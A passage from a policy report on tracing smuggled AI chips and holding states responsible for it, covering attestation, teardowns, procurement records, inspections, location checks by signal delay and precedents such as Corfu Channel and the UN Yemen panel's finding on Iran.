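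Copies of a serial number also survive in other people's files, whatever happens to the machine. In November 2026 Bloomberg used serial numbers in Chinese documents to identify a system with 72 Blackwell chips, made by the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte, at a Shanghai data centre. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Gigabyte matched the numbers to a server it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it didn't know how the server had reached China.

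The data centre has links to Alice Huang, who formerly controlled Megaspeed. Chinese central bank records show that companies linked to Huang used up to $270 million of AI equipment as collateral for financing, and much of that equipment was registered at the data centre. A lender wants to know exactly which machines it can seize, so a borrower has a good reason to record the real serial numbers.

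### What a powered-on check can and can't settle

Attestation exposes a swapped label because the GPU signs the inspector's challenge with a secret key stored inside it. If somebody puts a genuine label on a dummy server, like those in the Super Micro case, the dummy can't sign the challenge. If the label is on a different working machine, that machine signs with its own key, and Nvidia's records should show that the key and the label don't match. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend that inspectors take the simpler precaution of testing whether the equipment works and checking its labels for tampering.

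Attestation can't account for a GPU that is missing or switched off. Suppose a data centre has declared 1,000 modules and 960 pass the check. The inspector has no evidence about the other 40, which could be broken, in storage or diverted. If about 2% of modules are normally out of service, roughly 20 of the 40 need another explanation, but attestation can't show which 20. The inspector has to see the 40 modules in person, match their labels to the records and test a sample in a working server.

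Nvidia introduced this form of attestation with the H100, so inspectors also can't use it on older chips such as the A100, whose price has risen steeply in China.

### What altered marks prove about intent

An altered mark shows that somebody changed the item, but the reason may be innocent. Electronics companies sometimes grind the marks off chips in their own products so that competitors can't copy the design. A drone builder may have been deceived by a dealer who sold it re-marked chips. On AI servers, repairs separate modules from their original machines, and labels fall off or get damaged.

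The pattern of the changes helps distinguish these cases. One unfamiliar module among eight suggests a repair. If 200 servers all have labels that belong to other machines, maintenance is not a credible explanation. A false number is also stronger evidence than a missing one, since wear can remove a label but can't replace its number with another server's.

Even then, the alteration doesn't show what the person was trying to hide. Somebody might swap labels to claim on a warranty, conceal a theft or evade export controls. The timing and paperwork often reveal more about the motive. Moving labels the day before an export-control inspection is hard to explain as warranty fraud, and a false customs description on a relabelled box suggests that someone meant to deceive customs officers.

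A new mark can also help to identify whoever added it. In north-east Syria, CAR found the same distinctive extra mark on a varied set of weapons recovered after three Islamic State prison breaks. It concluded that the weapons had once shared a custodian, probably the Syrian National Army. An invented brand on AI hardware could likewise connect shipments that have different senders and recipients on paper.

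An investigator needs dated records from before and after the change to establish which holder altered a server. If the builder's factory scan and the distributor's receiving scan show the original number, and a photograph from the customer's warehouse shows a different one, somebody changed the label after the distributor received the server. The distributor's dispatch scan would show whether the label was changed before the server left for the customer.

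## Getting access to AI chips without a battlefield

Bloomberg got the serial numbers of the Gigabyte server in Shanghai from documents, so nobody had to enter the data centre. Investigators will rarely have such documents. Most smuggled chips run in guarded buildings and leave no wreckage to examine, so investigators need other ways to see the hardware, or at least its serial numbers. The table compares the main options.

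| Method | Who can use it | Whose consent it needs | Sample it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs seizure | Customs and export-control officers | The government of the country where the goods are | Shipments that aroused suspicion |
| Purchase from a dealer | Researchers, journalists, companies | The dealer; for Americans, probably BIS | Whatever dealers sell to strangers |
| Repair or warranty return | Nvidia, server builders, repair firms | The owner or the repair firm | Hardware that has failed |
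| Scrapped equipment | Recyclers and second-hand dealers | The recycler | Old models, years after their diversion |
| Procurement records | Anyone who can read them | Nobody, while the buyer publishes them | Purchases by public institutions |
| On-site inspection | BIS, or auditors it appoints | The operator and usually the host government | Machines at a declared site |
| Return request | BIS or auditors | The owner, usually through a condition of sale | A random selection from a list |
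| Remote location check | The chip's maker or BIS | The operator, usually through a condition of sale | Chips that are switched on and connected |

Investigators can check a random sample of chips only through inspections, return requests and remote checks, and they can sample only chips that somebody has listed. With the other methods, they can show that chips were diverted but can't estimate how many.

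### Seized, resold, repaired and scrapped hardware

A seizure can give investigators whole machines with their packaging and papers, as BIS's detention of Hsu's boards in Atlanta did. But because the machines have not yet reached their user, investigators learn a lot about the exporter and may learn nothing about the data centre they were meant for. Chinese customs officers could also seize Nvidia chips, since Beijing restricts their import, but they have no reason to send the serial numbers to Washington.

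An investigator can buy chips inside China, where dealers offer them fairly openly. A dealer may send a photograph of a module's label to prove that the module is genuine, and the serial number in the photograph could be enough to start a trace. US export rules forbid people to buy goods they know somebody exported illegally, so an American investigator would probably need BIS's permission to buy the chips. Chips sold by dealers are a skewed sample, because they leave out the servers that companies import for their own use.

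Repair workshops receive hardware from a wider range of owners. The larger of the two Chinese repair firms that Reuters described handles up to 500 AI chips a month, so one employee could pass on as many as 6,000 serial numbers a year, at considerable personal risk.

A lack of repair requests can also be a sign that chips have been diverted. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a customer with 1,000 GPUs should need four or five replacements a year, and the chance of needing none is about 1%. If such a customer never contacts the seller, the GPUs may be somewhere else. But they may also be in storage, or the customer may have bought spares, so a missing request is only a reason to visit. Chinese repairers report a much higher failure rate, which would make a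 lack of requests more suspicious.

Scrapped equipment will become a useful source of evidence later, since owners have only begun to retire H100s. Investigators could use a serial number found in a recycler's yard in 2029 to uncover a sale from 2023, but by then many of the sellers' records will be gone.

### The Huawei accelerator and the trail to Sophgo

The closest parallel to a weapons trace in AI hardware began in 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and sells its analyses, bought a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2. Since September 2020, US rules have barred the Taiwanese foundry TSMC from making chips for Huawei, so observers assumed that the Chinese foundry SMIC made the card's processor, the Ascend 910B. According to heise online's *Surprise*, TechInsights ground the processor down and found that TSMC had made it. Such identification is possible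 because foundries build transistors and wiring in slightly different ways. TechInsights had earlier used the same kind of analysis to attribute a Huawei phone processor to SMIC.

Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) made the finding public on 22 October, citing people who knew of the unpublished analysis. *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024) reports that by then TSMC had heard about it from TechInsights and had told the US authorities. TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside* adds that TSMC notified Taiwan's government. Citing Reuters' sources, it also reports that TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered chips matching the one in Huawei's processor.

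Before Sophgo's name came out, heise online listed three explanations. Huawei could have been using chips it had stockpiled before the ban, TSMC could still have been supplying Huawei directly or through another company, or SMIC could have learned to copy TSMC's technology more exactly than anyone expected. Stockpiling was plausible because Huawei had launched a laptop in 2023 with TSMC processors made in 2020. The match with Sophgo's orders makes supply through another company by far the best explanation, although the evidence for that match comes from anonymous sources.

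The match also raises the question of whether TSMC knew what it was making. heise online argued that it must have, unless the design differed greatly from the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei. TSMC said that it had shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020, which can be true even if Sophgo's chips ended up at Huawei. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cites industry sources who say that Huawei has used firms like Sophgo as proxies. Sophgo is the last known custodian, and nobody has published records of how the chips got from Sophgo to Huawei.

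TSMC could identify the customer from the pattern on the silicon, without a serial number, because a foundry makes each design for the company that ordered it. The same analysis of a smuggled H100 would lead only to Nvidia, which sells identical chips to many customers. Teardowns are therefore most useful for finding out who made a chip that its seller claims to have produced lawfully or at home. If an agreement limited chip production, inspectors would need to do this because a state could hide forbidden output behind a design company, as Huawei apparently did.

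### Later teardowns and the consequences

TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the newer Ascend 910C. Notebookcheck reports that this chip also contained TSMC silicon, packaged with older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that the silicon was the same as in the chip analysed in October 2024. If so, Huawei was probably using up old stock rather than ordering from TSMC in a new way. The two memory makers said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Their memory may also have passed through intermediaries, but TechInsights could not identify a buyer from the design because the memory is mass-produced.

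Particle.news also reports analysts' estimate that Huawei stockpiled nearly three million TSMC dies through Sophgo before the channel closed. Each 910C uses two, so the stock would be enough for up to 1.5 million 910Cs, less whatever had already gone into 910Bs. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and at that pace the full stock could last two and a half years. TechInsights exposed the supply line by examining a single card, but by then Huawei already had most of the dies.

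The US government put Sophgo on its Entity List in January 2025. BIS also introduced a rule requiring foundries to report quarterly on certain chip designers that order advanced processors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the reports cover the foundry's checks on who these customers are. The rule addresses the weakness the trace exposed, since a foundry can now be penalized for failing to ask who is behind a design.

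### What Chinese contracts reveal

C4ADS identified 56 restricted chips without examining any hardware, by reviewing Chinese procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. The chips cost 11.9 million yuan in total, or about $30,000 each. That is roughly the price of an H100 outside China, but if many of the chips were older A100s, the buyers paid a considerable premium. The buyers were in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing, which C4ADS takes as evidence of a nationwide pattern.

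A contract can show an investigator the buyer, supplier, price and stated purpose. A research institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s for a "refined communications management platform". The supplier, Unigroup Guoxin, is part of Tsinghua Unigroup, a technology group with links to the state. An investigator could ask Unigroup Guoxin where it got the chips but could not make it answer. Minzu University of China, which mainly serves ethnic minorities, bought a facial recognition server for its classrooms. C4ADS finds this worrying because of China's record of surveillance, but the published entry doesn't specify the chip, so readers can't tell whether the server contained restricted hardware.

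C4ADS argues that the institutions used their academic status to justify imports and to obscure ties to military and intelligence bodies. The published examples are better evidence of the ties than of the motive. Shanghai Maritime University, for instance, has supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state defence manufacturer, but the university wanted the chips to operate a container terminal remotely.

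The sample is also tiny. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, more than 8,000 times as many as C4ADS found. Institutions could hide later purchases by describing a server without naming its chips.

### End-use checks and who carries them out

In an end-use check, BIS visits the site where the chips are kept. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company first submit its licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a plan of the server racks and the names of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory and take photographs that record the time and place. They should also check the identities of the people accompanying them, given the staged inspection in the Super Micro case.

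BIS cannot inspect a foreign data centre at will. In China, its officers have to arrange visits through the Ministry of Commerce under a 2004 understanding, so the Chinese government decides when they come. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which limits what the company can receive. After another 60 days, BIS can move it to the Entity List. This gives the company a reason to press for the visit, but a buyer that already depends on smugglers has less to lose from being listed.

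Staffing is the other limit. In the first years of the chip controls, BIS had about a dozen officers posted abroad, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Even at three visits a week each, they could make only about 1,700 visits a year, and they are responsible for every controlled product from machine tools to chemicals. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not close the gap. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors, though no system for doing so exists yet. Auditors would add capacity, but an exporter that chose and paid its own auditor could look for a lenient one.

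Inspecting chips by video costs less than travelling to the data centre. Data centres could install fixed cameras that sign their footage with a built-in key, with each camera in view of another, or an employee could carry a camera around while an auditor gives directions. The operator might replace the footage with AI-generated video, so the auditor should make requests that nobody could prepare for, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as less effective than a visit, but their ratings are judgements, and nobody has tested the methods against a determined smuggler.

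### Random return requests

BIS could also have the chips come to its officials. It would draw serial numbers at random from a registry and ask the owners to send those modules to the nearest US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Officials would check each module and send it back, and a missing or late one would lead to an inspection. The formula for random audits of a registry applies here too, with *f* as the share of chips missing and *n* as the number of requests:

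*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, *P* with 60 requests is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Sixty requests work about as well for a data centre with 100,000 chips as for one with 5,000, but they are much less effective when only a small share is missing.

| Share of chips missing | Chance that 60 requests include one | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% | 598 |
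| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |

The burden on owners should be small, since technicians already replace about nine in every 2,000 chips a year and BIS could lend a spare while a module is away. These replacements could also cause false alarms. If the registry were a year out of date, there would be a 24% chance that an honest owner had already discarded at least one of the 60 modules. With monthly updates, the chance would fall to about 2%.

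The deadline might not catch a smuggler who still controlled the diverted chips. A flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours, so the smuggler could pull out a module and bring it back in time. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established carrier such as DHL, whose records should show where it collected the parcel. A smuggler who had sold the chips to strangers would find it much harder to retrieve a particular module at two days' notice. An owner might also send a different module with a false label, but officials could detect the swap by running attestation on a test server.

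Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise altered hardware. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The method works only with owners who have agreed to it, normally as a condition of a licence or a sale.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted *landmark server* at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. If the round trip takes time *t* and the chip needs time *p* to prepare its answer, the distance *d* between them satisfies

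*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) / 2

where *v* is the signal's speed. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for up to 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China, whose nearest point is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

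The check can prove that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because the traffic may have taken a roundabout route or the network may have been busy. An operator can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre links could make a distant chip look closer. This should work only against a check based on ordinary internet delays. A check based on the fastest possible signal avoids the problem, but it leaves more chips unconfirmed when they are in their declared locations.

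In a more serious form of cheating, an attacker could take control of a landmark server and falsify its measurements. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the chip's secret key the main weakness. Someone who extracted the key could copy it to a device near the landmark, and that device would answer on time while the chip worked in another country. Extracting a key from one chip may be expensive, but a state would have the laboratories to try.

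The location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a timing error of about a third of a millisecond. That accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The check also can't show who is using the chip.

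Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million and running the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. $12.5 million would buy only about 40 AI servers. They report that researchers have already built a basic version of the software for the H100.

The check's largest weakness is that it doesn't work during shipping, because a chip in a crate can't respond. It would not have detected Hsu's boards on their way through New York, or shown Nvidia whether Megaspeed's missing hardware was really in a warehouse. A regulator could reduce this gap by requiring each chip to report from its declared site within, say, 60 days of delivery, and treating a missing report as a reason to inspect.

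### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, combines delay measurements with operating data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as an option for customers, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that it became generally available, at no cost, in May 2026. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

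The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Megaspeed alone had imported more by November 2025. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The software's strongest check, attestation, also works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It doesn't work on the H100s and H200s that made up most of the smuggling in 2024, although they too contain secret keys.

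The Chip Security Act would turn such checks from company policy into law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman, has backed the act for the first time. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach it to the defence bill. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not voted on the combined bill. Faisal reports that the Commerce Department could choose inventory monitoring instead of location tracking, so the act could become law without requiring anyone to measure a signal delay.

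Rehman criticises the committee's text for asking only for "periodic" audits, since an operator who knows the date can move machines in or out beforehand. The Commerce Department could fix this in its own regulations, because "periodic" still allows it to choose random dates.

### China's and Nvidia's objections

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. The regulator worried that hardware that reports to an American company could also spy on its owner or switch itself off on command.

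Supporters of location checks can reply that measuring a delay requires neither ability. Scher and Thiergart note that such a check might reveal only a chip's general location, which is less than an inspector would see. Avellar and Grunewald would give the location software only a limited connection to the rest of the chip. But a Chinese owner can't easily confirm that the software does nothing else, and Fleet Intelligence does collect other data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also warns that governments could misuse hardware monitoring for unreasonable surveillance of legitimate users. China's objection therefore has some force against a system that Nvidia runs alone. Under an agreement, both sides could examine the code and run their own landmark servers.

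Nvidia has also objected on security grounds. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them. He distinguished these from optional software that the user controls, such as a lost-phone finder. His argument is strong against a remote off switch but weaker against a signed reply to a location request. The reply feature could still contain a flaw, but it would give an attacker much less to exploit.

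Nvidia's industry association has also questioned whether tracking is feasible, but according to Newsroom America, Congressman Foster says Nvidia privately told him it was. The H100 prototype and the 100,000 GPUs already covered are evidence that tracking is feasible, but they don't show that the method would withstand a hostile owner, because the customers who installed the software before November did so voluntarily. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the new requirement departs from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

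### What sellers can demand and what a state can refuse

Sellers and regulators have the most power before delivery, while the buyer still wants the chips. They can make a sale depend on inventory records, short-notice inspections, return requests and location software. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia now asks neoclouds who their customers are and what they need before it allocates any chips, and can take chips back if the data centre falls behind schedule. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

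After delivery, a buyer that breaks these conditions risks losing future supplies and support. That threat should deter a Malaysian cloud company that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but it would not deter a shell company that intends to disappear after one order.

In a state that won't cooperate, investigators can use only methods that don't need official permission. They can buy hardware from dealers, read published contracts, collect leaked documents and talk to people who have worked on the machines. With luck they can trace individual servers this way, but they can't establish how many others there are. The state can also make each method harder by shutting down dealers, removing contracts from public view or prosecuting informants.

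Even a state that admits inspectors may show them only part of what it has. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared nuclear sites in the 1980s and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably find hidden data centres. They would instead count chips as they leave the factories, or rely on declarations that inspectors verify on site, and then use cameras or location checks to make sure the chips stay where they are. For China, the count would also have to include chips that smugglers have already delivered.

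## From a traced chip to a state's responsibility

A smuggled H100 found in Shanghai is evidence that somebody broke American export law, but not that China broke international law. No international agreement forbids China from receiving the chips, and reselling them there is legal. States have no general duty to enforce each other's export controls, though prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan have brought diversion cases under their own laws.

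North Korea is an exception because the Security Council's ban of December 2017 covers all goods in HS chapters 84 and 85, which include servers and chips. If an H100 turned up in Pyongyang, that might already be enough to accuse the state whose companies had sent it of breaching the ban.

According to Ansari, proposals for wider agreements on computing power were still conceptual or in early negotiation in April 2026. Ansari also points out that export controls depend on somebody being able to verify how a buyer uses a chip and detect its diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. An agreement would have to create a duty for states before a traced chip could be used as evidence that one of them had breached it.

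### When a state is responsible

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as binding custom. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if its conduct breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct can be an action or an omission, but it has to be *attributable* to the state, which means that the law treats it as the state's own. The Articles attribute four main kinds of conduct to a state:

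- The conduct of its organs, such as ministries, the army and the customs service, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders.
- The conduct of other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that inspects cargo for customs.
- The conduct of people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

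If prosecutors prove that Greg Lui sold servers to the Chinese government, as an FBI official alleges, the purchase will be the conduct of a state organ. The purchase of the four A100s that C4ADS traced to a research institute under China's industry ministry is harder to attribute to China, because state funding or ownership is not enough. A Shenzhen trader's purchase is attributable to China only if the state directed it or later adopted it. But none of these purchases breaches an international obligation today, even if it is attributable to China.

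### What a state must know and prevent

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop private people from causing harm. The leading case began on 22 October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

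The judges let Britain rely on indirect evidence, provided it left no reasonable doubt, because a state can seldom collect direct proof on another's territory. They would not infer that Albania knew of the minelaying merely because it controlled the waters, and they did not make Albania prove its innocence. But Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts found that its coastal lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The judges added that a state cannot answer a request for an explanation merely by saying that it does not know.

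Britain had obtained some of its evidence by sweeping the channel for mines in November 1946 without Albania's permission. The Court ruled that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still considered the mines the navy had found. Agents who secretly removed a server from a Chinese data centre might likewise obtain usable evidence but put their own government in breach of international law.

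The Court examined control and prevention again in its 2007 judgment in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, which concerned the massacre of more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. Serbia had armed and financed the Bosnian Serb forces that carried out the killings. The Court held that this support did not make the massacre Serbia's own act, because there was no proof that Serbia had directed the killings or exercised effective control of the operation. But it found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. That duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use all means reasonably available, though it doesn't have to succeed.

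This duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the Court warned against applying its reasoning automatically to other treaties. An AI agreement would therefore need its own duty to prevent diversion. Under such a duty, Singapore could defend itself by citing its investigation of Megaspeed and its requests for foreign records, even if the servers reached China. A government that ignored specific warnings would have a much weaker defence.

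### The 2018 finding on Iran

The best precedent for using traced hardware to establish a state's responsibility comes from Yemen. Paragraph 14 of Security Council resolution 2216 requires every state to take "the necessary measures to prevent" the direct or indirect supply of arms to the Houthis. In its January 2018 report, the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen found that Iran had not complied with respect to ballistic missiles, storage tanks for a missile propellant ingredient, and Qasef-1 drones. Yet the panel acknowledged that it had no evidence of who had supplied the missiles or the tanks.

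For the missiles, the panel reasoned as follows:

1. The wreckage had the unusual tank layout and finless tail of Iran's Qiam-1 missile, and some parts had marks resembling the logo of an Iranian manufacturer.
2. The Houthis could not have made the missile by modifying their old Scud-C types, which had a known maximum range of 600 kilometres. The new missile flew more than 900.
3. The Houthis and their allies were not known to have such a missile in January 2015, so it had probably arrived after the embargo began on 14 April 2015.
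4. Iran had given no information about any change of custody, so it had failed to prevent the transfer.

The last step is the weakest, because the panel came close to treating Iran's silence as proof. Iran also had little time to answer, since the panel told it of the finding on 15 December 2017 and submitted the report to the sanctions committee 25 days later. Panel members visited Iran only the following week, but they added its response before publication.

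The evidence on the drones was stronger because the panel had sales records. A manufacturer had supplied one model of servo motor to a company called Tehran Hobby in mid-2015. Another had sold voltage converters to a second Iranian company, which had them delivered to a logistics firm in Hong Kong from August 2015 and paid through a bank there. Drones containing these parts could not have been old Yemeni stock. The traces led to private buyers and did not show that the Iranian government had sent the drones. The panel did not need to show this, because the resolution also required Iran to prevent private transfers.

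The panel traced three foreign components from the same consignment as the tanks to buyers in Iran. Their manufacturers had supplied them in August 2014, February 2015 and May 2015. Only the last, a hydraulic unit, was supplied late enough that it must have left Iran after the embargo began, which made its date very important for the tanks.

The UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2018) reached a more cautious conclusion about the missiles. UN staff examined debris from five of them, including three that the panel had inspected, and agreed that they shared key design features with an Iranian missile and contained parts made in Iran. But the staff were checking compliance with a different resolution, whose restrictions began on 16 January 2016, and could not establish whether the transfers took place after that date. Both conclusions can be correct,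 since the missiles could have arrived between April 2015 and January 2016. If Iran sent the missiles, the transfer date determines which ban it broke, because an earlier resolution had prohibited such exports from Iran until that January.

There might be no ban covering transfers made before an AI agreement took effect. If the agreement took effect in 2028, a 2024 transfer of an H100 to China would not breach a rule against new transfers. A chip made after the agreement began must also have been transferred after it began, but for older chips investigators would need shipping or installation records to establish the date of transfer.

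### Iran's reply and Russia's veto

In its *Letter dated 15 February 2018* (2018), Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN answered Saudi accusations about the missile launches by denying that Iran transferred arms to Yemen or made them there. Security Council Report's *S/2018/145* (2018) records a later letter that also rejected the panel's conclusions. According to the UN Secretary-General, Iran argued that Yemeni engineers could have upgraded the missiles Yemen already had. A Houthi leader similarly said that the movement built its missiles from old Soviet and North Korean ones.

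The panel had already considered upgrades and found that they could not account for the range. Iran's denial also left part of the accusation unanswered, because a government can truthfully say that it sent nothing and still have failed to stop exports by a company or a corrupt officer. Iran could have answered better with records showing where the missiles and components had gone, or what its officials had done to stop such exports.

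The dispute reached the Security Council on 26 February 2018, when Britain proposed a resolution that mentioned Iran's non-compliance. According to Security Council Report's *Yemen* (2018), Britain weakened the text before the vote by changing "expressing particular concern" about the finding to "taking note with particular concern" and removing a paragraph on taking further measures. Russia still vetoed the draft, which received 11 votes in favour and two against, with two abstentions. The Council then unanimously renewed the sanctions and the panel's mandate without mentioning Iran.

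At the UN Security Council's *8190th meeting* (2018), Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the panel's conclusions unconfirmed and selective, and said that the sanctions committee had not finished evaluating them. He argued that a text that could lead to coercive measures should be based only on verified facts. He also argued that Yemen held "a pile of weapons from the old days", according to Shephard Media's *Russia dismisses evidence of Iran-made missiles to Yemen*. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Rebuke of Iran* reports that Russia also claimed the United States and Saudi Arabia had fabricated evidence.

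Nebenzia's point about procedure was reasonable, since a panel's report is not a court judgment and the committee had first discussed it only a month earlier. But the old stockpiles cannot explain drone parts sold to Iranian companies after the embargo. The accusation of fabrication deserves more attention because Saudi Arabia, a party to the war, held the missile debris. However, the drone sales records came from manufacturers, and UN staff compared the debris with launch videos that the Houthis had released.

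### From a chip to a breach

Suppose investigators find a chip in state Z, and records show that its manufacturer sold it to company X. To hold Z responsible for failing to prevent the diversion, they would have to establish five things.

| Link | Evidence needed | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | A signed reply from the chip, matched to the maker's records | Somebody altered the label or moved the processor to another board |
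| The maker sold it to X | A sales record with the serial number, and a receipt from X | The record is wrong, or X never received it |
| It was in Z after the duty began | An inspection record, dated photographs or documents from inside Z | Somebody planted it, or it arrived earlier |
| Z knew or should have known | Warnings to Z, customs entries, official purchases | The owner hid it from the authorities |
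| Z broke a duty | The text of the agreement, and evidence of what Z did | Z took reasonable steps that failed |

The panel's work on the Qasef-1 shows how the sales record can fail. A Ukrainian company said that in 2009 it had supplied an Indian company with a satellite compass later found in one of the drones. The Indian company replied that it had never received a compass with that serial number. A scan by the buyer on receipt would settle such a disagreement.

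The fifth link is mainly a question of law. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the probabilities of the four factual links, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all of them hold is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

Suppose the investigators are 99% sure that the chip is genuine, 95% sure of the sale and 98% sure of the location, but only 50% sure that Z should have known. Then *P* is about 46%. Being certain that the chip is genuine would raise *P* only to 47%, but being 90% sure that Z should have known would raise it to 83%. Once attestation works, better hardware identification therefore adds little, and investigators should spend more effort on finding out what officials knew.

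The size of an operation helps show whether a state knew about it. Officials could easily miss one server in a laboratory, but 100,000 accelerators in eight-chip servers would draw about 125 megawatts, which a power company would have to supply. Like Albania's lookouts, the company would be in a position to notice the operation, but it would see only the demand for electricity, not where the chips came from. Official records are more specific. Chinese central bank records already list AI equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang used as collateral, so under a future agreement China could hardly claim that no public body had heard of that equipment.

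People can also testify about what officials knew. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for verifying AI agreements. The simplest way to show that a government knew is to send it a written warning with the chips' serial numbers and the data centre's address, after which it can't plausibly claim ignorance. But the warning may expose an informant, and the owner may move the chips before anyone inspects them.

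### Treaty duties that would shorten the chain

States have already agreed on a tracing system for small arms. Under the International Tracing Instrument, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2005, a state should ensure that every new weapon has a unique mark, normally with the maker's name, the country of manufacture and a serial number. It should keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records, including those of imports and exports, for at least 20. It should also answer trace requests promptly and explain why if it withholds information, for example to protect a criminal investigation or national security. The instrument is a political commitment and does not bind states legally.

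A binding version for AI chips would make refusing to answer itself a breach. It would also stop companies from discarding records after five years while the chips were still running. But most of the relevant sales records are in the United States, Taiwan and the countries that chips pass through, so the duty would help investigators identify X more than it would reveal what Z knew. Governments would probably also use a national security exception to refuse requests about military data centres.

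The table compares this duty with three others that an agreement could impose.

| Duty | What would count as a breach | What investigators would no longer have to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark chips and answer trace requests | No mark, no record or no answer | Why the answer is missing | Exceptions for secrecy |
| Register all chips in the country | An unregistered chip | Who sold it, and whether the state knew | Honest errors |
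| Admit inspectors | Refusal of access | Anything about a particular chip | The refusal may protect other secrets |
| Explain unregistered chips | No documented explanation by a deadline | Who sold them, and whether the state knew | A plausible false explanation |

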